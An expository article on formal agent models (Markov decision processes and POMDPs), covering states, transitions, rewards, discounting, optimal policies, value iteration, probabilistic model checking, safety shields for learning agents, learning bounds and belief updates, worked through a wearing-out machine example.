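# Formal agent models built from states, actions, transitions, policies, rewards and memory, and what they can guarantee about behaviour

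## What does each part of an agent specification say?

A formal agent model is a mathematical description of something that acts repeatedly in a changing world, such as a robot in a corridor, a backgammon program or a firm deciding when to replace its equipment. The model is usually a tuple, a list of mathematical objects in a fixed order. The most common model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of the possible states of a world, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of what follows each action, a reward, and a factor that scales down later rewards. Operations researchers developed MDPs in the 1950s for problems like machine replacement and catalogue mailing. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards how to act, now uses the same tuple, and some researchers extend it to agents built on language models.

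Once every part of the tuple is defined, claims about the agent's behaviour can be proved as theorems. The parts are the assumptions of those theorems, so their exact definitions matter.

### The parts that describe the problem

A state s is a full description of the modelled world at one moment, and S is the set of all states. A description is full if it includes everything relevant to the model's purpose. In *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, Puterman and Chan (2022) require the state to hold all the information that, together with the chosen action, determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A state can be a single number (the stock of one product), a list of numbers (the lengths of several queues) or a combination such as a Tetris screen plus the piece waiting to drop. The system is in exactly one state at a time.

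An action a is a choice the model allows the agent at a step, and A is the set of all actions. The modeller chooses how detailed the actions are. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives examples ranging from low-level actions, such as setting the voltages of a robot arm's motors, to high-level ones, such as deciding whether to go to graduate school. A step runs from one decision to the next, so steps can differ in duration.

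The transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For each pair of s and a, these probabilities must sum to 1 over all possible s′. Many random events may happen between two decisions, but T records only the probability of the net change in state.

The reward function R assigns a number, R(s, a), to taking action a in state s. Penalties are negative rewards. If the reward depends on the next state, R(s, a) is the average over possible next states, weighted by probability. Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty cans. If it searches on a low battery, the battery lasts with probability β and the robot collects r cans on average. Otherwise the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. So R(low, search) = βr − 3(1 − β). This averaging is harmless if only expected totals matter,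 but it erases the difference between a small steady loss and a rare large one. R(s, a) must also be a single number. Puterman and Chan imagine a fantasy game that gives out a sword, a shield and a vial of potion. The modeller must assign a number to each, and the decision maker is then indifferent between any two bundles with the same sum.

The last part is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives in one step and about 3.5 if it arrives in ten. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite when γ is below 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a second interpretation, in which the process has a chance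 of 1 − γ of stopping at each step and the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, described discounting in terms of money, as the present worth of income n days ahead, and called the undiscounted case substantially more difficult.

Authors list the components slightly differently. Kaelbling and colleagues write the MDP as (S, A, T, R) and introduce γ later, with the agent's objective. Puterman and Chan put the planning horizon (the number of decisions, possibly infinite) before the other four components and leave out γ. The form (S, A, T, R, γ) is useful in practice because two problems that differ only in γ can call for different behaviour, and in this notation they count as different problems.

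### The Markov property as a demand on the states

The definition of T already contains a strong assumption. Its only inputs are the present state and action, so nothing earlier can make a difference:

Pr(next state = s′ | the whole past, present state s, action a) = T(s, a, s′)

Under the Markov property, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends treating this as a restriction on the state, rather than as a claim that the world has no memory, which would be false of nearly everything. If some fact about the past affects the future, the state has to include that fact.

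*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957), the paper that gave the subject its name, shows what a state needs to record. It considers a machine with k separate sources of trouble, where the chance of a breakdown depends on how many items the machine has produced. The state is a list of k counts, (n₁, n₂, …, nₖ), in which each nᵢ is the number of items made since someone last examined source i. These counts contain the part of the history that affects the next failure, so the state can omit the rest. Recording only that the machine is working would not be enough, because a freshly examined machine and one that nobody has opened for a month may both work but have different chances of breaking down.

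Including these counts in the state makes the model much larger. If each count can take a hundred values, a machine with three sources of trouble has a million states. A modeller who drops some of the counts to keep the model manageable may well lose the Markov property, and nothing in the notation will show this.

### The parts that describe the agent

The policy π determines what the agent does. It is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, based on the information available to it. Puterman and Chan state explicitly that policies are not part of the model's definition. S, A, T, R and γ describe a problem that any number of agents, competent or not, can face, so they don't determine what a particular agent does.

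The simplest policy maps each state to one action, π(s) = a. A randomised policy gives a probability π(a | s) to each action. A policy may also change with time, which is often sensible when the number of steps is finite, because behaviour that suits a long future may be pointless on the last step. For example, servicing a machine is pointless if it is about to be scrapped.

The action can also depend on the past if the agent has memory, M, which is whatever it carries from one step to the next and can act on. Specifying memory requires a set of possible contents, a rule that updates the contents after each step, and a policy that takes them as an input. The largest possible memory is the complete history of states and actions, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With three states and two actions, there are 3 × 6⁹ possible histories, about 30 million, by the time the agent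 meets its tenth state. A memory of just the last two actions has four possible contents. If the state is fully visible, an agent that maximises expected discounted reward in a finite MDP can do just as well without memory.

The "Markov" in Markov decision process refers to T and R, and the agent's behaviour need not satisfy the Markov property. Suppose an agent services its machine after every second run. The agent's next action depends on what happened two steps ago, so the machine's next condition does too. The sequence of states is then not a Markov chain, although the problem is still an MDP.

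*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats everything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's own motors and sensors, as well as the computation of the reward, even when that happens inside the robot's body. The formal agent is therefore much smaller than the physical object people would normally call the agent.

A problem, a policy and a starting state together fix the probability of every possible course of events. One such course is a trajectory:

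s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …

Here rₜ is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. (Many authors, Sutton and Barto among them, number that reward t + 1.) The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s, π]

A value is the average return over all possible runs, and it may not be close to the return from any one of them.

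### When the agent cannot see the state

In an MDP the agent always reads the present state without error. Kaelbling and colleagues open with a robot for which this fails. It navigates an office building in which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and it may be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. For such cases they use the partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds two parts. Ω is the set of observations the agent can receive. O is the observation function: O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has just led to state s′. With the discount factor included, the tuple is

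(S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ)

Because the observation function O depends on the action, the model doesn't need a special category for actions that gather information. Asking for directions, for example, is an ordinary action that makes the next observation more useful.

*A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) uses the example of a machine in good or bad condition, which its owner can leave alone, inspect or repair. For each action, the observation function O is a table with a row for each true condition and a column for each message. If the table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the message identifies the condition and the problem is an ordinary MDP. If one column is all 1s, the message is always the same and carries no information. Most of the interesting cases lie between these two, where the policy cannot take the state as its input and the agent has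 to act on its latest observation or on some memory of earlier ones. A common choice of memory is the belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states.

Monahan separates POMDPs from problems in which the transition probabilities are unknown. In a POMDP, only the current state is hidden, and every element of the model counts as known. A modeller can make an unknown breakdown rate part of the hidden state, but must then supply the candidate rates and their starting probabilities, which also count as known.

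### Where the formalism came from

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) already outlined an agent specification, with a physical system, a set of quantities that determine its state, and certain times at which someone must make a decision. Bellman's 1957 paper added transition probabilities that depend on the decision. Its motivating example was a machine with k sources of trouble.

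Ronald Howard came to the same structure through a commercial problem, mailing catalogues to customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. His 1960 book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, presented a method for finding the best policy. Howard (2002) recalled that the book used artificial examples because the Sears work was proprietary. Blackwell (1962) credited the book with solving the discounted problem.

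Models with hidden states, called POMDPs, followed soon after. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and names Aoki and Åström among those who then developed the idea in control theory. Åström's contribution was *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). The subject stayed largely in operations research until Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra set out, in a 1998 paper, to connect that literature with AI. AI planning researchers had mostly treated a plan as a sequence of actions. A fixed sequence rarely goes as expected when actions can misfire, so the paper replaced it with a policy, which maps situations to actions.

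### A machine that wears out

A machine much simpler than Bellman's is enough to show a complete MDP. It is Good, Worn or Broken, and at each step its owner can run it or service it:

- S = {Good, Worn, Broken}
- A = {run, service}
- γ = 0.9

The table gives T and R in full. Each row is a state-action pair, and the three middle columns give the probability of each next state.

| State | Action | Next: Good | Next: Worn | Next: Broken | Reward |
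|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Good | service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn | run | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Worn | service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | service | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A Good machine has to become Worn before it can break. A run that starts in Worn earns 10 even if the machine breaks during it, because the reward depends on the state in which the run began. Broken has two rows because T and R need an entry for every state-action pair, even when the choice of action no longer matters.

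Broken is an absorbing state, meaning that it leads only to itself, so Bellman's 1957 theorem does not cover this machine. Bellman proved that the best expected undiscounted total over N steps grows at the same steady rate from every starting state. His proof requires every state to be reachable from every other, which he ensured by giving every transition a positive probability. Here the total from Broken stays at 0, while the total from Good can grow without limit, so no single rate fits both. Discounting with γ = 0.9 removes this problem by making both totals finite.

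One possible trajectory starts in Good:

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Probability of that next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good | run | 10 | Good | 0.9 |
| 1 | Good | run | 10 | Worn | 0.1 |
| 2 | Worn | service | 0 | Good | 1 |
| 3 | Good | run | 10 | Worn | 0.1 |
| 4 | Worn | run | 10 | Broken | 0.2 |
| 5 | Broken | run | 0 | Broken | 1 |

From then on every reward is 0, so the return is 10 + 9 + 0 + 7.29 + 6.561 = 32.851. Given those actions, the probability of this exact sequence of states is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.0018. The owner serviced the Worn machine at step 2 but ran it at step 4, so the policy must have been randomised or have used the time or some memory of the past. A fixed rule from states to actions would have chosen the same action at both steps.

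### Consistent models and true ones

This tuple is consistent because every row of probabilities sums to 1, no entry is negative, R has a number for all six pairs, and γ is below 1. That is enough for a mathematician to start proving things about it, but it doesn't show that the tuple describes a real machine accurately. If the Worn row changed from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6, the tuple would still be consistent, though at most one of the two versions can be right about any particular machine.

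The simplest way for a consistent tuple to be false is to have wrong numbers, but its states can also be wrong. Suppose a real machine breaks on 10% of its first runs after it becomes Worn and on 30% of later ones. No single entry in the Worn row is correct for every run. An average taken from the maintenance log would fall between the two figures and look plausible, so the error could go unnoticed. Splitting Worn into two states would fix it. An event that the modeller never listed, such as a mechanic repairing the Broken machine, has no probability in the model.

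Only evidence from outside the model can settle such questions. The Sears model was tested against such evidence. It had about 50 states, and its transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's customer-address system. It predicted that a new mailing policy would raise the profitability of the catalogue business by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. By Howard's account, the policy held up first on a closely monitored sample of customers and then on the full list, where the results closely matched the predictions. This supports the model, though mainly its predictions about the policy Sears adopted, and less its predictions about policies that nobody tried. Other applications required changes to the form of the model as well as new numbers. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, reports that practical situations had repeatedly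 forced generalisations of the strictly Markov model. Maintenance and replacement were among the problems he had in mind.

A guarantee proved from a tuple holds for any system that the tuple correctly describes, but a tuple can be consistent and still describe no real system. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics when they state their planning problem. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* lists accurately known dynamics and Markov states among the assumptions behind an exact solution, and calls those assumptions "rarely true in practice".

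## What can be proved once every part is fixed?

For a finite MDP with γ below 1, a best policy exists and a short program can find it. Anyone who knows T can calculate how likely a policy is to cause a breakdown, and can build a filter that blocks the actions leading to one. If an agent has to learn T and R by trial and error, some theorems bound how long it behaves badly. These results need different assumptions, and the machine that wears out fits some of them much better than others.

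### A best policy exists

If S and A are finite, T and R stay the same over time, and γ is below 1, then some fixed rule from states to actions is optimal from every starting state. The same rule is therefore optimal for the owner of a Good machine and the owner of a Worn one. Kaelbling and colleagues credit Howard with this result, and the lecture notes *MDP Basics* present a version of it as the "fundamental theorem of MDPs".

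Another set of lecture notes, *Infinite horizon MDPs*, proves that no policy can beat this rule, even one that randomises, changes with time or uses the whole history. *CertRL* (2020), a library of proofs for the proof-checking program Coq, proves a narrower version of the theorem that considers only stationary policies, which ignore the time and the past.

Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

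V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. An optimal policy picks, in each state, an action that maximizes this sum.

The equation has exactly one solution, even though V* appears on both sides, because the right-hand side brings any two sets of guesses closer together. Suppose two lists of guesses, v and w, with one number per state, differ by at most d at any state. When each list is put into the right-hand side, the rewards are the same for both. The averages over next states differ by at most d, since averaging cannot widen a gap, and multiplying by γ reduces this to γd. Taking the best action doesn't widen it either, because the action that is best under v is still available under w, where it is worth at most γd less. So the new lists differ by at most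 γd. If v and w both solved the equation, the right-hand side would leave them unchanged, so their largest difference would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, that difference must be 0. The Banach fixed-point theorem adds that a solution exists and that repeating the calculation from any starting guesses approaches it.

This solution still has to be connected to the returns of actual policies. *Infinite horizon MDPs* does this by cutting off the future after N steps. If no reward exceeds M, the rewards after that point add at most γᴺM/(1 − γ) to the return. For the machine, this limit is 12.2 after 20 steps and 0.003 after 100. With a large enough N, a finite problem therefore approximates the infinite one as closely as needed, and a planner can solve the finite problem by working backwards from the last step.

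For any particular policy the maximum disappears, leaving ordinary linear equations. If the owner runs the machine when it is Good and services it when it is Worn, they are

V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(Good) + 0.1 V(Worn)]

V(Worn) = 0.9 V(Good)

so V(Good) = 10/0.109 = 91.7 and V(Worn) = 82.6. If the owner always runs the machine, the equation for Worn is V(Worn) = 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 V(Worn), which gives 35.7, and V(Good) comes to 69.5.

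Testing single deviations from the servicing policy is enough to show that it is optimal. Running a Worn machine once and then returning to the policy is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 82.57 = 69.45, less than the 82.6 from servicing it. Servicing a Good machine once and then returning to the policy is worth 82.6, less than the 91.7 from running it. Neither change helps, so the policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation. Since the equation has only one solution, no other policy of any kind does better.

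With infinitely many states, the Bellman equation can have solutions other than the true value. In an example that *Infinite horizon MDPs* takes from Bertsekas, the state is any non-negative number s, the only action moves it to s/γ, and every reward is 0. The true value is therefore 0 everywhere, but V(s) = αs also satisfies the equation for every α, because each step divides the state by γ and discounting multiplies the next state's value by γ. Only the bounded solution, V(s) = 0, is correct.

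### Finding it by value iteration

Value iteration turns the uniqueness proof into an algorithm. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In each pass over the states, called a sweep, it calculates the value of every action in each state using the previous sweep's values, and keeps the largest as the state's new value. The table shows this for the machine.

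| Sweep | Good | Worn, if run | Worn, if serviced | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 17.2 | 9 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 22.4 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 39.8 | 28.8 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| 66 | 91.7 | 69.4 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The figures after t sweeps are also the best expected totals for an owner with exactly t steps left. Running a Worn machine and risking a breakdown is better with four or fewer steps left, and servicing it is better with five or more.

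The values only approach V*, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule. Kaelbling and colleagues stop when a sweep changes every value by less than a small ε. The policy that is best according to the final values then has a value within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimum at every state. For the machine with ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.18, about 0.2% of the value of Good. Sweep 66 is the first to meet the condition. The bound is very loose by then, because the policy chosen this way has been optimal since the fourth sweep. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the policy often becomes optimal long before the values converge.

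The bound loosens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, the same ε allows a loss of almost 20, but with rewards of up to 10, the values could be as large as 10,000.

Computers have checked much of this theory. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) derives the Bellman equation from first principles in the proof assistant Isabelle and proves that an optimal policy exists when γ is below 1. It also proves that two algorithms work in finite time. Value iteration produces a policy within any chosen distance of the optimum, and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, produces an optimal one.

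### The probability of an event

An owner may care less about expected return than about whether the machine ever breaks. Fixing the policy removes all choices and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single row of probabilities for the next state. We can calculate the probability of any event, including a breakdown, from these rows.

If the owner always runs the machine, starting from Good, the probability that it is still Good after 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%. The probability that it is Worn, summed over all the steps at which the wear could have begun, is 0.9²⁰ − 0.8²⁰, or 11.0%. The probability that it is Broken is the remaining 77%. Given unlimited time, the machine breaks with probability 1, after 15 steps on average.

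| Policy | Value of Good | Value of Worn | Broken within 20 steps of Good | Broken eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run when Good, service when Worn | 91.7 | 82.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always run | 69.5 | 35.7 | 77% | 100% |

The zeros in the first row follow from the possible transitions, without any arithmetic. Running a Good machine leads only to Good or Worn, and servicing a Worn one leads only to Good, so no sequence of steps ends in Broken. Changing the wear rate or the breakdown rate would not affect this result, because it depends only on which entries of T are exactly 0.

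"Broken is never reached" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates a safety property does so by some definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. "The owner eventually services the machine" is not a safety property, because the owner could still service it no matter how long they have waited.

Probabilistic model checking automates such calculations. The user supplies an MDP or a Markov chain and writes the question as a formula. One example from *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) is Pmin=? [F unsafe], the query for the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever entering an unsafe state (F stands for "eventually"). For the machine, with Broken as the unsafe state, the answer is 0 from Good or Worn and 1 from Broken. Gross and Spieker use such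 results to grade language models' answers about what is possible and what is best in seven small MDPs. A reasoning model passed 85% of the test cases, and a model with a billion parameters did worse than the random baseline.

Questions about "ever" have no discount factor, so the uniqueness argument no longer applies. Let p(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching Broken from s. For the machine,

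p(Good) = min{0.9 p(Good) + 0.1 p(Worn), p(Good)}

p(Worn) = min{0.8 p(Worn) + 0.2, p(Good)}

Any number between 0 and 1, used for both states, satisfies these equations, because the option of servicing a Good machine forever adds only the statement that p(Good) equals itself. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0, which value iteration finds here by starting from 0.

The usual stopping rule for value iteration can also give a wrong answer. If a device breaks with probability 0.00001 on each use, the probability that it eventually breaks is 1. Value iteration's estimate rises from 0 to 0.00001 on the first sweep, so a program that stops when values change by less than 0.001 would report 0.00001. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) describes this unsoundness as one of several threats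 to model-checking results. A published replacement algorithm contained an omission that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and an implementation of another ran forever on some inputs.

Their remedy is interval iteration, which tightens a lower and an upper bound until they are close. It first simplifies the sets of states in which an agent can circulate indefinitely, so that both bounds approach the same answer. Kohlen and colleagues proved the algorithm correct in Isabelle and extended the proof to low-level code, including the rounding of decimals. The verified program was about as fast as existing tools. Its users no longer have to trust a hand-written version of the algorithm, but they still have to trust the MDP.

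### Shielding a learning agent

Model checking can show that a finished policy is safe, but a reinforcement learning agent changes its policy as it learns, and it finds out which actions are bad by trying them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

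To build it, they treat safety as a game against the environment. An abstraction of the MDP lists what may happen after each action and leaves out the probabilities, and the environment may choose any outcome on the list. For the machine the construction takes three steps:

1. Mark Broken as dangerous.
2. Mark any state from which the environment can force a move into a dangerous state, whatever the agent does. Worn escapes, because servicing it always leads to Good. Repeat until nothing changes.
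3. In the states left over, allow only actions whose every possible outcome is another such state.

The resulting shield forbids only running a Worn machine. Any learner using the shield keeps the machine intact from the first step, even if it chooses actions at random. The learner may still earn nothing, since an owner who services the machine at every step satisfies the shield and has a value of 0.

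In larger problems, a shield must look further ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flowed out.

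The shield is provably correct and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some MDP consistent with the abstraction, allowing that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield is no longer required to prevent violations. A violation can only follow such an event. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, notes that a shield can keep a drone out of states marked "collision" but cannot make its vision system classify objects correctly.

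Avoiding all risk is often impossible. A drone in gusty wind may have no action with zero risk, so researchers have tried to build shields that allow a small probability of disaster. The overview describes one design that permits an action if the agent could still keep the total risk within a threshold after taking it. Suppose the machine's owner accepts a 20% chance of ever breaking it. Running the machine once when it is Worn carries that risk, provided the owner always services it afterwards, so the shield permits the run. The next time the machine is Worn, the shield permits a run again by the same calculation. An owner who always runs the machine is therefore never blocked, and breaks it within 20 steps with probability 77%. The overview acknowledges this weakness. The design can still help. In its drone experiment, lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, and shields that allowed some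 risk gave faster learning and higher reward than either no shield or a zero-risk one.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the permitted risk is strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs for which no shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy. In the paper's example, a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in, so if it allows the disastrous action in the left room, it has to forbid it in the right room, which blocks a safe policy. Heck and colleagues instead construct shields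 that are as permissive as they can be without becoming unsafe. These shields require an arbitrary choice of which risks to allow, and they often have to keep track of the agent's history.

Where the model comes from also matters. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, which is possible because the environment is a program. When the transition probabilities are unknown, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model that allows a range of them and shields against the worst case. Its guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as data arrive and has to trade off safety against exploration. For example, an owner who never runs the machine when it is Worn will never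 learn how often running it in that state breaks it.

### How long a learner behaves badly

Learning theorems don't assume that the agent knows T and R. The early ones describe what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. For example, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state directly from experience, converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This result doesn't guarantee anything about the agent's behaviour after a finite number of steps.

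Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave the first finite bounds for general MDPs without assuming the agent can reset to a start state. In the discounted case, their algorithm stops in some state and outputs a policy whose value from that state is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible. The number of actions it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, the largest reward, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). They note that the agent has to observe the state and that there must be few enough states to treat each one individually.

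*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) evaluates a learning agent by counting its mistakes. A step is a mistake if the expected return from following the agent's current policy from its current state is more than ε below the optimum. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes over an infinite run stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The definition doesn't limit when the mistakes occur or how bad they are.

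One such algorithm, R-MAX, builds a model from its own experience and assumes the best about any action it has not tried enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its mistakes number at most

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

where S and A now stand for the numbers of states and actions. With the machine's rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1 on that scale, this comes to 18 billion. It is a worst case over all MDPs of that size, and Strehl and colleagues say such bounds can be far too conservative in practice. They also prove that some MDPs force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ). For the same figures and δ = 0.05, that expression is about 2,500.

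Under this definition, an agent can break the machine and still make few mistakes. R-MAX keeps running a Worn machine until it has enough data. If it requires 20 trials, the machine survives them all with probability 0.8²⁰, about 1%. Once the machine is Broken, the optimal value is 0, so every action is optimal and the agent makes no further mistakes. An agent that breaks the machine on its fifteenth step therefore makes at most fifteen mistakes. Kearns and Singh's guarantee has the same property, since it compares the final policy with the best one from the state where the agent ended up. They explain that under discounting, a learner can never make up for its "youthful mistakes".

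Another measure, regret, is the total reward that an optimal policy would have collected over some number of steps, minus what the learner collected. The servicing policy keeps the machine Good on ten steps out of eleven in the long run, so it earns an average of 9.09 a step. Once an owner's machine is Broken, their regret grows by about that much at every step, forever. Regret bounds have to rule out such cases, and they often do so through the diameter, which is roughly the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two most distant states. The machine's diameter is infinite because nothing leads out of Broken, so a bound that grows with the diameter gives no guarantee. Strehl and colleagues object that quantities like the diameter may be hard to determine in advance.

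If a shield prevents the learner from running a Worn machine, the machine can only be Good or Worn. It goes from Good to Worn in 10 steps on average and back in one, so the diameter is 10 and the regret bound is meaningful again. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a fixed shield and its environment together still form an MDP, so algorithms that converge on MDPs still converge. But the owner has to know beforehand that running a Worn machine can break it and that servicing it cannot.

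### The shared premise

These theorems all assume the tuple, but some use more of it than others. The value of 91.7 depends on every number in the rows that the policy uses. "Broken is never reached" depends only on the zeros in T. A PAC bound doesn't need the numbers, but it requires a finite set of visible states and experience generated by a fixed T and R, so it doesn't cover a machine whose breakdown rate drifts over the years. A policy proved optimal is optimal for R, even if R isn't what the owner wanted.

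## When does an agent need memory, and what must it remember?

An owner who can tell a Good machine from a Worn one needs no memory to reach the best possible value, 91.7. If the two look alike, the owner has to infer the machine's condition from its remembered history, and the best achievable value falls to 72.7. Without memory, the owner can achieve at most about 69.7.

### With a visible state, memory is redundant

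In a finite discounted MDP, some fixed rule from states to actions is optimal, so memory cannot raise the best achievable expected return. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) that for every policy that uses the past, optimal or not, some memoryless policy has exactly the same expected return.

Their proof uses the occupancy μ(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. The expected return is the sum of R(s, a) μ(s, a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same return, whatever the order of their visits. To copy a policy without its memory, take the share of visits to s on which it chose a, and choose a in s with that probability:

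π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′)

Since T depends only on the present state and action, matching these shares reproduces the whole flow of visits from state to state.

The smallest example has one state and two actions, one that changes nothing and one that ends the episode. Suppose a policy continues twice and then quits. With γ = 0.9, its occupancy is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for continuing and 0.81 for quitting. The memoryless copy therefore continues with probability 1.9/2.71, about 70%, at each step, and has the same occupancies. But the original always quits at its third step, while the copy sometimes quits at once and has a 3% chance of continuing ten times or more. The copy therefore breaks the guarantee "never continues more than twice", which the original satisfies. Memory can matter to a guarantee about single runs even when it makes no difference to the expected return.

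The theorem applies to policies that clear their memory at the start of each episode, so it doesn't cover a learner that carries its data from one episode to the next.

### What a hidden state can cost

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, construct a problem with two states that look identical. In the first, action A earns R and leads to the second. In the second, action B earns R and leads back to the first. The wrong action costs R and leaves the state as it was. With R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

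| Agent | Value |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 100 |
| Alternates between A and B | 100 or 80, depending on the start |
| Tosses a fair coin at each step | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | −80 or −100, depending on the start |

An agent that always takes the same action can be right once and then gets stuck. Choosing actions by coin flip lets it move again, and an agent that remembers its last action makes at most one mistake. The differences in total reward between these agents grow in proportion to the reward size R, so an agent can lose an unlimited amount of reward by confusing just two states.

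Kaelbling and colleagues note that robots following fixed rules from observations to actions tend to get trapped in loops, and that some randomness helps. *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Littman with a proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

### Updating a belief

An agent in a POMDP knows which actions it has taken and what it has observed. If it also knows T and O, it can calculate a belief state b, in which b(s) is the probability that the present state is s. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

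b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

This is Bayes' rule. The sum is the probability that the action leads to s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of arriving in s′ and observing o. The denominator is the total of these products over all s′, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look the same. The agent can move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that would hit the end of the corridor stays where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be in any cell except the goal. It then moves east twice without seeing the goal.

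| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| First move east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| No goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second move east | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| No goal in sight | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

After the first move, for example, cell 2 has probability 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300, all of it from cell 1. The agent then sees that it isn't at the goal, so the probability of cell 3 drops from 0.333 to zero and the other entries are divided by the remaining 0.667. After two moves, the agent is probably at the east end, where it started, even though the ordinary cells all look the same to it. It can't rule out the other two ordinary cells, because either move may have gone the wrong way.

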